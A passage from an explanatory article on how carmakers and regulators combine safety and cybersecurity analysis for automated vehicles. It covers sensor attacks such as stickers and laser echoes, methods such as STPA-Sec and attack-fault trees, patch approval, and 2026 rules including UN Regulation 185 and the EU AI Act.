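Manufacturers still cannot ignore the signs in the last row, because they must also assess "any other relevant risk". But a carmaker and an approval authority could reasonably disagree about whether a sticker is relevant. The remedy listed for laser echoes is security controls for systems with remote access, which would do nothing against light, so the manufacturer has to find a suitable remedy itself. The regulation has a better idea under falsified driving data, where it suggests comparing data from different sources.

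Some researchers would include these attacks in the safety process. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) says that researchers usually treat them as a cybersecurity problem, but argues that malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment a car has to drive in. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the SOTIF process to examine which parts of a system fail when an attacker has compromised some of its sensors, and whether the system as a whole stays safe.

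Treating attacks as a reliability problem lets engineers test the car's response to a strange sign without deciding whether vandals, weather or an attacker altered it. The approach is weaker when it comes to choosing the tests, because a safety team would naturally favour signs that cars meet often, while an attacker looks for one that makes the car fail. It would make sense for security specialists to choose the difficult inputs and for the safety team to judge how the car responds.

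### Methods that join the two analyses

A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports claims about a system's safety. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud proposed adding security to safety cases in *Security-Informed Safety: If it's not secure, it's not safe* (2013), cited in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). Suppose a carmaker claims that its car will not brake for a phantom obstacle because the lidar and camera would both have to be wrong. A security-informed case also needs evidence that an attacker cannot easily deceive both sensors or corrupt the software that compares their outputs. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020) found very little published use of security cases in the car industry.

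Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec extends a safety method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Engineers list the commands a controller can give, work out when each would be dangerous, and then look for what could cause it to be given at those times. For example, braking hard is dangerous if the road is clear and a truck is close behind. The software might give that command because of a broken sensor, spray, or a false echo sent by an attacker, and STPA-Sec lists the deliberate cause alongside the accidental ones. The method does not require an estimate of how often attacks occur, but without one the list does not show which cause to spend money on first. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that existing studies mostly cover separate driving modules and lack a full analysis of end-to-end systems.

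By combining a fault tree with an attack tree, engineers can calculate the probability of an unwanted event, such as hard braking on a clear road, from the probabilities of the basic events that could cause it. The fault tree starts with the unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. The attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into the ways to achieve it. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a version in which an attack tree is attached beneath a basic event in the fault tree. Under "the lidar reports a false object", one branch might lead to road spray and another to an attacker with a laser.

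The attacker's branch needs a probability that is hard to justify. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns against combining safety and security into a single number, and instead looks for the attacks that offer the best trade-offs. If one attack takes two days and succeeds 2% of the time, and another takes 100 days and succeeds 18% of the time, the analysis keeps both because neither is better on both counts. It discards an attack that takes 150 days and succeeds 10% of the time, because the 100-day attack is faster and more likely to succeed.

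Other hybrids include *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), which builds security into the automotive hazard analysis. There is little evidence that joint methods find more hazards than separate safety and security analyses. In guidance from the University of York, researchers considered security in the hazard analysis of a research vehicle and identified extra alarms and monitoring for its machine-learning components. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that a more mature vehicle might have given different results. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a survey that found no model able to represent the interactions between safety and security precisely. A fair test would have several pairs of teams analyse the same vehicle for the same number of hours, with some pairs working jointly and others separately,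 and count the real hazards each pair found.

### Patches that reopen an approval

Joint analysis also has to continue as the car changes. Suppose a security team learns of a new laser attack and makes the lidar software reject suspicious clusters of points. This change could make the car miss a pedestrian, so the safety team has to repeat its tests. If the tests require 10,000 hours of driving and the company has 50 test cars that each drive 20 hours a day, they take ten days. Cars on the road stay vulnerable during that time unless their use is temporarily restricted.

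Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must also notify the approval authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for a further assessment. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) warns that in aviation, changing a single line of code can cost millions of dollars. It proposes automating parts of the assessment so that engineers redo only what a change affects. That should help where the components are fairly independent, but retraining a neural network can change its outputs for almost any image.

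Several companies usually have to cooperate on such a repair. Hamad and Steinhorst write that a modern vehicle has 70 to 100 control units and more than 100 million lines of code from numerous suppliers, and that responding to an incident can take days or weeks. Regulation 155 requires a response only "within a reasonable timeframe". A separate security team may act faster than a joint one, which is a fair argument for keeping some division of labour, provided the safety team sees a patch before it reaches the cars.

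### The law in late 2026

Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to log data that helps investigators analyse attempted and successful attacks, and to report on new attacks at least once a year. The logs could help explain unexpected braking, but only if they keep enough raw sensor data to distinguish spray from a laser, since an "obstacle detected" entry would look the same for both.

A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system. It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and objections from more than a fifth of them would block adoption.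 China has a separate mandatory standard that also covers lost communication.

A safety case could easily include attacks through the physical scene, such as a sticker that misleads the car's sensors, but reporting rules might not cover them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal on which security problems manufacturers should report. The proposal replaces "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is one of the car's control units) with any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit. This is broader because a threat would be reportable even if nobody had broken into the unit. Whether it covers attacks like the sticker depends on what counts as a cybersecurity threat.

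The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attacks on AI, but it has little direct effect on cars. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, and names poisoned training data and adversarial examples. But the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval law, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. The European Commission has to take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, so those requirements could apply to cars later.

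The United States is not part of the agreement behind Regulations 155 and 185. It belongs to a separate agreement, for which the same UN forum prepared a parallel text on automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may incorporate that text into domestic law once it is formally established.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no government approval before selling them. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency's 2024 emergency-braking rule includes false-activation tests, in which a car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or while passing between two parked cars. Both are accidental triggers that a manufacturer knows about in advance.

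NHTSA's strongest tool is the recall, which it can use whether a defect comes to light through an accident or an attack. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although no criminal was known to have used the flaw. In principle, the agency could treat a car that brakes for false laser echoes the same way. It would first have to decide that the weakness is a safety defect, and the manufacturer could argue that every lidar accepts some light it did not emit.
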